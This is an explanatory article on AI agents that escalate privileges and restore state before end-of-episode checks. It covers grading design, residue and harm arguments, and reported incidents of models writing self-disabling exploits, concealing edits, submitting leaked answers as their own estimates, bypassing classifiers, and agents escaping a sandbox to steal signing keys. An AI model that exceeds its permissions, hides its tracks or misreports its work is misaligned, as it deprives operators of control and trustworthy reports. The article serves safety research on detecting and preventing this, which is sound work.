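# Transient privilege escalation: AI agents that gain access, use it and restore the original state before they are checked

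## Episodes, privileges and end-of-episode checks

In transient privilege escalation, an AI agent gains unauthorised access to part of a computer system, uses it, and gives it up before anyone checks the result. The topic combines computer security, which has long dealt with intruders who acquire permissions they should not have, and research on AI agents, which has more recently come to rely on automatic checks of whether an agent did its task. Many of these checks inspect the system only after the agent has stopped, so an agent that has restored the original state by then gets the same verdict as one that never exceeded its permissions.

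### Agents, episodes and training

An AI agent here is a language model that can use tools. The model writes a command or a function call, ordinary software executes it, and the model reads the result before choosing its next action. An agent can search files, edit database records, run programs or change settings this way.

An *episode* is one run of an agent on one task, from its first step until a grader scores it. The *state* is the condition of the system at a given moment, which consists of the contents of its files and databases, its running programs, and its permission settings. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in the episode. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent's last message may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation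 exists in the database.

Researchers usually formalise an episode as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t, the system is in state s_t. The agent receives an observation o_t, which normally covers only part of that state, and takes an action a_t. The system then moves to state s_(t+1). In *ProgAgent* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools by writing code, a verifier program computes a reward of 0 or 1 from the state at the final turn. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses the same arrangement and calls the reward "sparse" because the agent gets a single number for the whole episode.

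Reinforcement learning uses this number to adjust the model so that the actions in well-rewarded episodes become more likely. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained models this way on 165 simulated customer-service tasks. The model attempted each task eight times, and each attempt earned 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then gave each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. A successful attempt gets the same +0.58 even if the model read files it should not have read along the way.

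### Privileges and escalation

A *privilege* is authority to read, change or run something in a computer system. A Unix-like operating system, for example, records whether each file's owner, a particular group of users and everyone else may read, write or execute it. Organisations also bundle permissions into roles, so that any account with the role "report operator", say, can read the sales tables and write to the reports folder. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a person or program uses to prove its right to an account or role. A copied credential usually works as well as the original, so an agent that finds an administrator's password in a configuration file can use the administrator's authority even though no permission setting has changed.

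*Privilege Escalation*, an entry in MITRE's catalogues of attack techniques, defines escalation as gaining higher-level permissions on a system or network, commonly through system weaknesses, misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Its examples include root access, which allows almost any action on a machine, and ordinary user accounts with access to a specific system or function, so the term covers modest gains as well as total control. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1068 Exploitation for Privilege Escalation* describes the classic case, in which an intruder starts inside a process with few permissions and exploits a bug in an operating-system component that runs with more.

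*Excess privilege* is any authority, high or low, that an agent can use at a given step beyond what its operators have authorised for that step. If they authorise administrator rights only for installing one package, the agent has no excess privilege during the installation, but it does if it still holds those rights ten steps later. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so an agent that grants itself access after a "permission denied" error has escalated even if it did so because that was the quickest fix.

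### How an end-state check works

An *end-state check* is a test that reads only the final state of the system, or compares it with the starting state. The best-known examples come from τ-bench, a family of benchmarks from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. In the original version (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent works for a simulated shop or airline, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow and functions that read and change a database. For each task, the benchmark stores a goal state, meaning the database as it should look afterwards. When the conversation ends, a program compares the actual database with the goal state.

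*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes one run of an airline task. A customer with seven reservations suspects that some are duplicates and asks the agent to sort them out. The run earns the full reward of 1.0 because the database ends with the two conflicting reservations cancelled and the refunds recorded.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a later member of the family, added a telecom domain in which short test functions replace the full comparison. For example, a task might begin with the customer's phone in airplane mode and end with a test of whether the phone has service. The framework can also check the trajectory, for instance whether particular tools were called, but the telecom tasks do not use that option. Likewise, the banking domain in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the state as the database plus the complete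 interaction history, but bases the reward on whether the final database is correct.

A goal state says what should be there at the end. It takes a stricter design to catch everything that should not be. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, test agents on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and copy the database tables before and after each run. A program then computes three sets:

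- rows in the later copy that are missing from the earlier one (additions);
- rows in the earlier copy that are missing from the later one (deletions);
- rows with the same identifier in both copies but different contents (modifications).

A run fails if the two snapshots differ in any way that the task did not call for, except in fields that the task's author has excluded, such as a "last updated" time. *Agent-Diff* calls this rule a closed-world invariant. It makes the check about as thorough as a comparison of two snapshots can be.

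Some benchmarks' end-of-episode checks miss changes that the task didn't request. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) uses two terms from program specification to describe what a check can cover. The postcondition is that the requested change happened, and the frame condition is that nothing else changed. One task in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, asks an agent to send payment requests to coworkers who owe money for a dinner. A correct run sends three requests, but when Abrich repeated the last one, the benchmark's tests still passed the run. Across 48 tasks, the audit confirmed six such duplicates that passed, and three published training methods compute their rewards from the same tests. The fourth payment request was still in the database when the tests ran, so a better end-state check that counted new requests caught it.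 That count would not catch an agent that undid its own changes before the tests ran, because the database would no longer hold anything extra.

### Why designers like them

The most obvious reason to grade episodes by comparing databases at the end is cost. Training in particular requires many grades. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 165 tasks with eight attempts each and 25 passes through the data come to roughly 33,000 episodes. A program can compare that many databases without anyone reading a conversation. Anthropic describes graders written as code as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible. A second language model acting as judge costs more and can give different answers on the same run, and human graders are slow and expensive.

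The verdict is also hard to dispute, because the database either contains the refund or it does not. A judge of conversations would have to decide how much it matters that a simulated customer phrases the same request differently on every run. In Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the March 2026 release of the family, success in the banking domain still depends on correct database updates, not on how convincing the conversation sounds. Zhao and colleagues add that when only the outcome is rewarded, a model cannot earn points for tidy formatting or well-formed tool calls while failing the task.

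Designers want end-of-episode checks to ignore the route an agent takes, because most computer tasks have many correct solutions. Two independent lookups can happen in either order, and one agent can use a script to do in one step what another does in ten. A grader that requires one particular sequence can therefore fail correct work. Anthropic reports that checks on the exact order of tool calls proved too rigid, and advises engineers to grade what the agent produced, "not the path it took". The verifiers in *FACET* (2026), a system that generates practice tasks for agents working in a command-line terminal, likewise ignore the exact commands and intermediate files.

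Some designers base part of the score on the steps the agent takes. *EnvFactory* (2026) uses a training reward that combines a score for the final database with a score for how closely the tool calls match a reference sequence, minus a penalty for length. Under this reward, an unusual but harmless solution loses points for differing from the reference. But a check that ignores the steps also passes agents that reach a correct result improperly. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found violations behind 27 to 78% of the successes that τ-bench reported.

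### Banning actions and penalising effects

One of two broad ways to write a rule against escalation is to list forbidden actions. An operator might block the command that runs a program as administrator, or forbid changes to permissions outside the project folder. The list can also cover sequences of actions. The tool that Sharma and colleagues built extracts "forbidden edges" from an agent's instructions, each of which specifies a tool call, a second call that must not follow it, and the reason. Bans are easy to state and enforce, because software only has to match each action against the list.

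A list of banned commands is hard to make complete because an agent can usually get the same result in many ways. An agent that cannot run a command as administrator might edit a scheduled script that the system runs as administrator, or log in with a password it found in a file. Whoever writes the list has to anticipate every such route. Bans can also stop an agent from using a listed command for a purpose its operators would have approved.

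The alternative is to penalise the effect, which here is holding unauthorised administrator rights, however the agent got them. The same penalty then applies to routes nobody foresaw. But someone has to measure the agent's authority, which is harder than matching commands, and decide how bad each level of it is.

Whether a check covers actions or effects is a separate choice from when it runs. *Agent-Diff* evaluates only the effects that remain at the end of an episode. A ban on administrator commands applies to actions, and software can enforce it at every step. A crude ban may therefore stop a brief escalation that a sophisticated end-of-episode check of effects misses, provided the agent uses a banned command. A penalty on effects can also apply at every step, but only if something measures the agent's authority while the episode is running.

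### Four episodes

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a nightly reporting job that has stopped working. The agent is allowed to read and edit files in the job's project and to restart the job. It repairs the job in 40 steps. Each step gets a score for the agent's excess privilege: 0 if it has none, 1 if it can read a neighbouring project's files, and 4 if it has administrator rights. The scores are judgements about severity, and another security team might well give administrator rights a 10.

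Now take four versions of the episode. All of them end with a working report job.

| Episode | Excess privilege along the way | Steps with excess privilege | Level after step 40 | End-state check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Level 4 at steps 11 to 13, then restored | 3 | 0 | Passes |
| B | Level 1 for 20 steps, then restored | 20 | 0 | Passes |
| C | Level 4 from step 11 to the end | 30 | 4 | Flagged |
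| D | Level 4 three separate times, one step each, restored each time | 3 | 0 | Passes |

The check in the last column is thorough and modelled on *Agent-Diff*. It copies the project files, the file permissions and the list of administrators before step 1 and again after step 40, and it accepts only the changes that the repair required. Episode C fails because the agent's account is on the list of administrators in the second copy but not in the first, and the repair did not require adding it.

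In Episode A the same entry is added to the list at step 11 and is gone after step 13. Neither copy contains it, so the comparison finds no addition or deletion. Episode D repeats this three times with the same result. In Episode B the agent gives itself access to the neighbouring project's folder and later removes that access, which leaves the permission as it was. The folder's "last updated" time may differ, but task authors set the check to ignore fields like that.

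Even C fails only if the check covers the list of administrators. Many benchmark tests would check only whether the report was correct, and would therefore pass all four.

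## What transient privilege escalation is, and what restoring the state leaves behind

Episodes A, B and D differ in how much authority the agent took and how long it kept it, but they share a pattern. An episode contains transient privilege escalation when all of the following are true:

1. The agent gains authority that its operators have not authorised.
2. The agent uses that authority for something other than giving it up.
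3. The agent removes the authority before the end-state check, so that everything the check reads has its starting value again, apart from changes that the task called for.

Episode C is ordinary privilege escalation, because the agent still has administrator rights when the check runs. The words "other than giving it up" are there because an agent usually needs administrator rights to take itself off the list of administrators. Without those words, an agent that gained administrator rights and dropped them at once would count as having used them.

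*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation on every resource that it can bring about at a given moment, directly or through a credential or tool within its reach. This authority extends beyond the agent's permission settings to include, for example, anything it could do with a password it has found.

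Giving an agent too much authority is different from the agent gaining it. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant summarising the open issues in one GitHub repository. The assistant needs only two read-only tools on that repository. If the user signs in with a broad access token, it gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository the user can access. The extra access is a risk, but the assistant did nothing to get it.

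The right response is less clear when the operators permit each individual action. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a sequence of tool calls that are each authorised but whose combined effect is not. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and send email could email the records to a stranger. The agent has not exceeded its authority if the operators only listed permitted calls, but it may have if they also banned certain combinations, such as sensitive data together with untrusted input and a channel to the outside.

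### Why the definition leaves out motive

An agent might restore a system's original state for any of three reasons. It may be tidying up, just as a programmer who changes a setting to debug something normally changes it back. It may have been told to leave the environment as it found it, and following this literally means reversing an escalation nobody knew about. Or it may be restoring the permission to hide what it did.

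The end-state check gives the same result in each case, and the neighbouring project's files were open to the agent for just as long. Operators also have to infer a motive from the agent's written reasoning or its internal activity, and these can disagree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which an early version of the model gave tidiness as its reason for making an exploit disable itself, while its internal activity pointed to concealment. A definition that required concealment would leave cases like this uncounted until someone determined the motive.

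An agent often needs no motive to escalate its privileges beyond finishing its task. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to install software. It forced one installation past a confirmation prompt, installed another package system-wide, and then tried to install a third as administrator, which the system blocked. After each technical failure, it moved to a more privileged operation without reconsidering the plan.

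What operators should do next depends on why the agent restored the original state. If an instruction to clean up caused it, they can reword the instruction to require the agent to report permission changes. An agent that was only being tidy will probably leave the logs alone, so a log should be enough to find the next escalation, but an agent that was hiding something has a reason to tamper with the log too.

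### Temporary elevation that operators approve

An agent that runs one approved command through sudo looks much like the agent in Episode A. Sudo is a Unix program that lets an ordinary user run a command with administrator rights. The agent has those rights only while the command runs, but its operators approved this, so it gained nothing unauthorised. The approval covers only its stated purpose. If the operators approved the installation of one package and the agent also uses sudo to read payroll files, it has escalated. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that sudo lets people elevate their privileges for a specific task without holding them permanently, and argues that agents need a comparable system.

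Companies manage temporary access on a larger scale with *just-in-time access*. In Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, an administrator can make a user "eligible" for a role. The user must activate the role before using it, which may require a second proof of identity, a written justification and someone else's approval. The activation then expires after a set period. An agent that gains rights this way and loses them when they expire has done nothing wrong.

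Both arrangements apply the principle of least privilege, that users should have only the access their tasks require. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces a control in which the US standards agency NIST extends this principle to "processes acting on behalf of users", a description that fits AI agents. NIST's full catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, also has entries for temporary and emergency accounts and for dynamic privilege management.

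*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of setting permissions task by task to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Companies settled for broader roles because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, which software can read to work out the permissions as it assigns the task.

Parkinson and colleagues propose granting agents extra authority as a lease, with a shorter maximum for more powerful authority. With their example settings, an agent could hold read access for 60 minutes, write access for 20 and administrator access for just under 7. They also allow for a policy that lets an agent hold certain access briefly but not permanently. In their worked example, an agent repairing a failed software build reads the code first, asks for write access once it knows what is wrong, and gives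 that access up six minutes later. If it had asked for both read and write access at the start, for 20 minutes, write access would have stayed open more than three times as long. The figures come from a short simulation, and the researchers have not yet tested the scheme on working agents.

All these schemes are meant to keep elevation short, so a detector that flagged every brief elevation would flag agents that follow the recommended practice. It would also miss an agent that kept its elevated rights. To tell Episode A from an approved repair, a monitor needs a record of what the operators authorised and when.

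Expiry can also end an escalation that nobody approved. Suppose an agent tricks a system into issuing a ten-minute administrator token, uses it, and lets it lapse before the check. It makes sense to count this as removal, even though the agent removed nothing itself, because it chose a kind of access that would disappear without further action.

### Unused access, open reports and kept copies

Suppose an agent adds itself to the list of administrators, finds that it doesn't need the rights, and removes the entry. This falls outside the definition because the agent did nothing else with the rights, but it still had excess privilege until it removed the entry. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for measuring how long agents can use permissions they no longer need, distinguishes between the authority someone has granted, the authority an agent can reach and the authority it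 exercises. An auditor can use this distinction to record that the agent had dangerous access without claiming that the agent did anything with it.

Another agent might write in its final message that it gave itself administrator rights for three steps and then removed them. This is still transient privilege escalation, and a check that reads only files and permissions wouldn't detect it. The disclosure lets the operators change an exposed password or warn the neighbouring team, but they can't assume it is complete. *Are Computer Hacker Break-ins Ethical?* (Spafford, 1990) makes this point about human intruders, noting that someone who had caused damage would also claim to have been "just looking".

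An agent may also restore the permissions on a folder but keep a copy of a file from it. Whether this counts as transient privilege escalation depends on what the check covers. If the check compares the project folder before and after, a copy saved there shows up as an extra file, so the agent has not restored everything the check covers. The episode does fit the definition if the copy is on an outside server, because it doesn't show up in the comparison.

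### Types of residue

A kept copy is one kind of *residue*, which is whatever remains after restoration. The table gives examples from the job of repairing the nightly report.

| Residue | Example | Where it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Information learned | The agent has read the neighbouring project's sales forecasts | The agent's context, meaning the text it works from, and any notes it saved |
| Copies | A forecast file in a temporary folder or on an outside server | Storage that the check does not read |
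| Outputs that depended on the access | The repaired report contains figures from the forecasts | The checked files, where it looks like correct work |
| Delayed effects | A script that the agent scheduled as administrator runs the following night | The list of scheduled jobs |
| Ability to regain access | The agent knows the administrator's password, or has created a second account | The agent's context or the list of accounts |

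A wider end-state check could find some of these, for example by listing scheduled jobs and accounts and searching temporary folders. Problems in outputs are harder to find because the task requires the report to change, so someone would have to trace where the figures came from. The types also overlap. A remembered password is both information and a way back in, and changing the password on the system blocks the way back in but doesn't remove the memory.

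Restoring the system's state can't remove what the agent has learned, because that information is in the agent's history. The agent chooses each action based on this history, h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, o_t), which contains everything it has observed and done so far. If it opens a secret file at step 12, the contents arrive in observation o_13. Removing the permission at step 13 changes the system's state, but o_13 stays in the history and can influence every later action.

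Parkinson and colleagues' design accounts for this by labelling an agent's session once the agent has held access to sensitive data. The label lasts until someone discards the agent's context. In their simulated attack, a malicious instruction on a public page makes an agent obtain read access to eight private repositories. About 15 minutes after that access ends, the agent tries to submit a change to a public repository, and the system still refuses because of the label. The method is approximate, since it can't follow data that the agent has already passed to an unrelated person or program.

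Security rules for leaked information distinguish between machines and people. The NIST control on information spills, which SPARTA's *IR-9* reproduces, requires organisations to eradicate the information from contaminated systems and look for other systems it may have reached. For people who have seen it, the guidance in myctrl.tools' *IR-9(4) Exposure To Unauthorized Personnel* is to tell them which laws and restrictions apply. An AI agent falls between the two. Operators can delete its context and saved notes, unlike a person's memory, but first they have to know that it saw the information. Deletion also does not undo what the agent has already done with the information.

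### The argument that no lasting change means no harm

Some intruders, Spafford wrote, claim that they are doing no harm and changing nothing. Applied to AI agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. An act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.
2. A fully reversed escalation leaves the system as it would have been without the escalation.
3. An escalation affects people only through the state of the system.
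4. So a fully reversed escalation harms nobody.
5. Operators should penalise an agent only for harm.
6. So they should not penalise a fully reversed escalation.

Designers who grade only final states need not believe this, but their checks produce the verdicts it recommends.

The most direct objection is that an escalation can leave residue that affects people even after the system's state is restored. An agent that has read salary records, for example, has intruded on the employees' privacy even if every file is unchanged. An end-state check also can't establish that a reversal was complete, because it shows only that the variables it reads match. The agent may have left a copy or a scheduled script somewhere else.

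Another objection is that the agent can cause accidental damage while it has the access. A deletion command with a mistyped path would normally fail with a permission error, but with administrator rights it succeeds. Spafford notes that ignorant or careless intruders have accidentally damaged many systems. He thought that most of the damage from the Internet Worm, a self-copying program that overloaded thousands of machines in 1988, came from program faults and unexpected interactions. People with permission also have accidents, and Microsoft lists accidents alongside malicious actors as a reason to limit access.

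Someone else can also exploit the access while the agent holds it. Yu and colleagues gave the small model Qwen2 7B a simulated mail task. After the agent had sent an approved message, an untrusted delivery receipt contained an instruction to send another to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine runs in which the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three in which each permission expired after its step. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but one task and one model provide little evidence of how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere. Keeping escalations short gives only limited protection because a disclosure can take seconds, as Parkinson and colleagues point out.

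Operators have to choose a rule for many escalations, so they have to count the risk even in episodes where, as a defender of the argument can point out, it never became harm. If one brief escalation in 1,000 causes an accident, 10,000 will cause about ten.

Another objection is that breaking an authorisation is wrong in itself. In *Harm Principles*, the legal philosopher James Edwards discusses Arthur Ripstein's case of someone who enters a home without permission, naps in the owner's bed and leaves, with no discernible effects. Edwards accepts that this wrongs the owner even if it harms nobody. Courts have taken a similar view of land. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 case in the casebook chapter *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, the defendant had surveyed part of the plaintiff's land without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge saw no trespass, but the appeal court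 held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass. In a later case, reprinted in *Ownership*, a jury awarded the Jacques $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages for an intentional trespass. The court ruled that a jury may award punitive damages even when the other damages are nominal.

These comparisons are imperfect because a company's permission settings are not a home. *Computer Hacking and Ethics* offers a closer one when it compares password hackers who say they are only looking around to joyriders who say they aren't stealing the car. Both overlook the owner's loss of a sense of order and safety. In practice, the company can no longer rely on its permissions. It may have denied access to a folder because of a contract or legal duty the agent knows nothing about. If the agent ignores the restriction whenever it expects to put everything back, whether the restriction holds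 depends on the agent's judgement.

Discovering a break-in creates work for the system's owner even if the intruder changed nothing. Spafford points out that whoever is responsible for a critical system must "fear the worst" after a break-in and check all of it, because the intruder's word is not enough.

### Where the argument holds

Sometimes a reversed escalation harms nobody. Suppose an agent works on a disposable test machine that contains only invented data and has no network connection. It makes itself an administrator, changes a display setting, changes it back and gives up the rights. If the operators then delete the machine and the agent's context, it is hard to name anyone who is worse off.

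Whether even this is harmless depends partly on what harm means. Edwards describes an account that defines harm as whatever diminishes a person's prospects in life, and neither the nap nor the test-machine escalation does that. On an account from the philosopher Joseph Raz, making people worse off than they are *entitled* to be is also harm, so violating someone's rights can be a harm in itself.

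Operators may have a reason to penalise the test-machine escalation even if it harmed nobody. Edwards argues that the law can prohibit harmless trespass to prevent the harmful kind. If it allowed people to enter homes whenever they would do no harm, some would enter a house they believed to be empty and find the occupant there. An agent can likewise be wrong about which escalations it can reverse, so operators who plan to use the same model on real systems have a reason to discourage the habit on the test machine.

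Spafford does allow breaking into a computer in an emergency, for example to get medical data that could save a life when no authorised user can be found. The break-in is justified because it prevents a greater wrong, and that justification would be just as strong if the intruder left the system changed.

Restoration can still reduce the penalty. The court in *Dougherty* said that the amount of damages may depend on what the trespasser did and how much injury the land suffered. By the same reasoning, Episode A, in which the agent gave up administrator rights after three steps, deserves a smaller penalty than Episode C, in which it kept them for 30 steps and still had them at the end.

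## What AI agents have been seen to do

AI agents have escalated their privileges in many documented cases, but few public accounts describe an agent that then restored the original state. The closest case to Episode A is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company restricted to selected partners because of its hacking skills. Other cases match only in part. In one, the agent wrote a self-deleting script but told the user about it. In another, agents left many of their changes in place.

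This evidence comes from companies' internal use of their models, from tests and from training. The setting affects how far a case applies to ordinary use, because testers may switch off safeguards or give agents tasks they cannot complete by permitted means.

### A workaround that disabled itself

The Mythos Preview case happened during internal use at Anthropic. An earlier version of the model was working in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and needed to edit files it did not have permission to edit. After a long search, it found a way to run its own code with privileges Anthropic had not meant it to have. It also designed the code to disable itself after running. According to a comment in the code, this was to keep later file comparisons clean.

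As in Episode A, the agent gained authority it hadn't been given and arranged for it to disappear after use. The card doesn't describe an automatic check at the end of the session. The most likely check in this kind of work is a programmer comparing the files before and after, and the agent's comment mentioned this sort of comparison. If the code removed itself completely, the comparison could show the edits but not how the agent had made them.

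The card also mentions a case, apparently the same one, in which the model made sure its unauthorised edits would not appear in the Git history, which records changes to code. A reviewer relying on that history would have missed the edits too.

### What Anthropic's tools show about motive

Anthropic used two methods to study the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits this activity into "features", each of which tends to become active around one kind of content, such as malware or secrecy. An activation verbalizer is a version of the model trained to turn the activity at a single point in the text into a short English description.

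The model's text described its plan as "sneaky", and features related to backdoors and malware were active as it wrote the plan. When it ran the cleanup commands, a feature for strategic manipulation became active, and the verbalizer produced "cleanup to avoid detection". A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active while the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit. Anthropic concludes from this and similar episodes that these earlier versions were aware their actions were deceptive.

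This is fairly good evidence that the model represented the cleanup as a way of avoiding detection, because that concept came up more than once. Verbalizers can invent details, so Anthropic treats a concept as solidly established only if it comes up consistently, especially at several points in the text.

It is weaker evidence that the wish to avoid detection caused the cleanup. In another session, a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a script that would switch off permission checks. The model agreed with the block, then tried to get around it by leaving the setting for the user to add later, and the classifier blocked that too. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, yet the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model saw its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking that the model was getting around a check, without showing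 that it thought this was wrong.

Researchers can test whether a feature affects behaviour by artificially raising or lowering it, which is called steering. Anthropic used steering on a session where the model had searched a computer's memory for credentials. Lowering a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model stopped considering it. Strongly raising the feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused to continue. So an active feature can make an action more likely or less likely. Anthropic reports no steering experiment on the self-disabling exploit.

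Concealment is therefore a better explanation than tidiness alone, but the agent may have had both reasons. Anthropic calls the clean-comparison explanation technically plausible. It is more confident that the serious incidents with these models were attempts to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not steps towards an unrelated hidden aim.

### How often Anthropic found cover-ups

Anthropic gives two rates for earlier versions of Mythos Preview:

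- In under 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, or fewer than one in 100,000, the model took an action that it appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal it.
- In under one in a million Claude Code transcripts, automated monitoring that reviewed the records afterwards found a clear cover-up.

It found no clear cases in the final version.

The two rates have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. Both cover concealment of any kind, so the rate for concealed privilege escalation must be lower. But they count only what Anthropic noticed, so they exclude any agent that hid its actions well enough to avoid detection. Anthropic adds that cover-ups may be more common where the opportunity for one is more obvious.

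Reckless actions without a cover-up were more common. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In several cases the model obtained credentials the company had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services and the source code repository. The company's automated tests had not clearly shown the severity beforehand, because this behaviour occurs in long sessions on networked computers, which the tests cannot easily reproduce.

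### An answer the agent could not unlearn

In another internal Claude Code session, Mythos Preview had instructions not to access certain database records, which held the figure it was supposed to estimate. While fixing a different bug, it later ran a search that matched more records than intended, including the one with the answer. It did not tell anyone. Instead, it submitted the leaked figure as its own estimate and widened the range of uncertainty around it, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

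The search seems to have been accidental, since no worrying features were active when the model wrote it. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information activated strongly. The verbalizer produced "I cannot undo seeing this information".

The agent could already read the records, although its instructions put them off limits, and it had done nothing to gain that access, so this was not privilege escalation. It is still a good example of residue, because the figure stayed in the agent's context and went from there into its answer. The search changed nothing in the database, so there was nothing to restore, and comparing the database before and after would show no difference. When the figure went into the answer, the agent could still have disclosed what it had seen, but it did not.

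Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a later model, reports tests of the same kind of honesty. All the Claude models tested sometimes concealed that they had seen data they were told not to use. They were less likely to admit using it when the testers called this "cheating". Mythos 5 was dishonest about as often as the others, but it volunteered that it had seen leaked information much more often than earlier models did. An operator may therefore get a more honest answer by asking an agent which records it used than by asking whether it cheated.

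### A self-deleting script that the agent disclosed

The June card also describes an episode that looks much like the Mythos Preview exploit. During a capability test, Mythos 5 lacked permission to edit files it needed for its task, and concluded that its sandbox, the isolated computer it was working on, was broken. It left a script where a process with administrator rights might later run it. The script would give the agent access to the files and then delete itself.

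This time the agent was open about it. In its reasoning, it considered whether a human reviewer would find the script appropriate or alarming, and decided that a reasonable operator would prefer a "safe, transparent workaround" to a failure. It labelled the script with comments and explained it in its final message to the user. It also saved a note for later sessions to remove the script if the files had become editable.

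The final message described what would happen if a privileged process ever ran the script, which suggests that the escalation had not yet happened. If so, the script was still there when the agent finished, and an end-state check that covered its location would have found it. The episode fits the definition less well than the Mythos Preview case, in which the agent ran its cleanup commands during the session.

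Anthropic found self-deleting workaround scripts in under 0.001% of the completions (single model responses) it reviewed. It found none that the agent had hidden from the user, but it separately reports rare cases of Mythos 5 covering its tracks after a workaround. The reviewed traffic was internal and mixed ordinary use with tests, so these figures are not rates for deployment alone. The two self-deleting exploits show that a script's design reveals little about the agent's motive. One agent explained its script to the user, while the other's internal activity pointed to concealment.

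Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports further workarounds. During internal deployment, Mythos 5.1 got around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started subagents (agents that work for it) with their permission checks switched off. Together these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low in severity.

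The card's summary of these cases doesn't mention the model restoring anything, though an agent that only reads files has little to restore. Mythos 5.1 was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which is one reason to avoid drawing strong conclusions from the small number of known cover-ups.

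### Administrator access at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got out of their sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks. OpenAI had run the tests without its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

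Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, including Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages so that they would not need direct internet access. On 13 July, they stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrator tokens. Anyone with this key can make a token that the server accepts as genuine. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material and token-making code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server's storage. They used these to make a new administrator token. OpenAI notes that agents that could make new administrator credentials did not need to maintain hidden software on the server to keep their access open.

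The ability to regain access is therefore a particularly important kind of residue. An agent with the signing key could discard its administrator token before every check and make another afterwards, so a check that listed accounts and running programs would find nothing unusual. In this incident, a search of the server's storage could have found the leftover key material, but agents had also sent a signing key to an outside site, which such a search would not cover.

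OpenAI discovered the activity through an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July from a security monitoring tool. The tool had detected unusual requests, associated with Artifactory's roles, to the systems that manage accounts and permissions. Because it detected the requests themselves, the alert did not depend on what the agents left behind. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials, and gained root access to a machine in OpenAI's cloud.

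OpenAI did not stop the tests after an earlier alert on 27 June, when its monitoring detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to end. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

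The incident is only a partial match for transient privilege escalation because the agents left so much in place. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created, shut down six groups of programs they had started, and disabled 311 software repositories they had used to exchange messages. An end-state check of the account list would have caught those 22 accounts. OpenAI's timeline does record a cleanup at 17:11 on 19 July that deleted programs and storage agents had created. The entry does not identify who did it, so it may or may not be a case of agents restoring the original state.

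### Choosing more powerful tools than a task needs

Researchers have better data on how readily agents use more authority than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. In each task, the agent had six tools to choose from, three with lower privileges and three with higher. For example, to answer a question about a user's calendar, an agent might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also open emails and files. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could do the job by itself.

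The researchers also made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily with errors unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. The agent had up to five turns, so it could retry or switch to another lower-privilege tool. The researchers counted a task as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool while it still had a lower-privilege one left to try.

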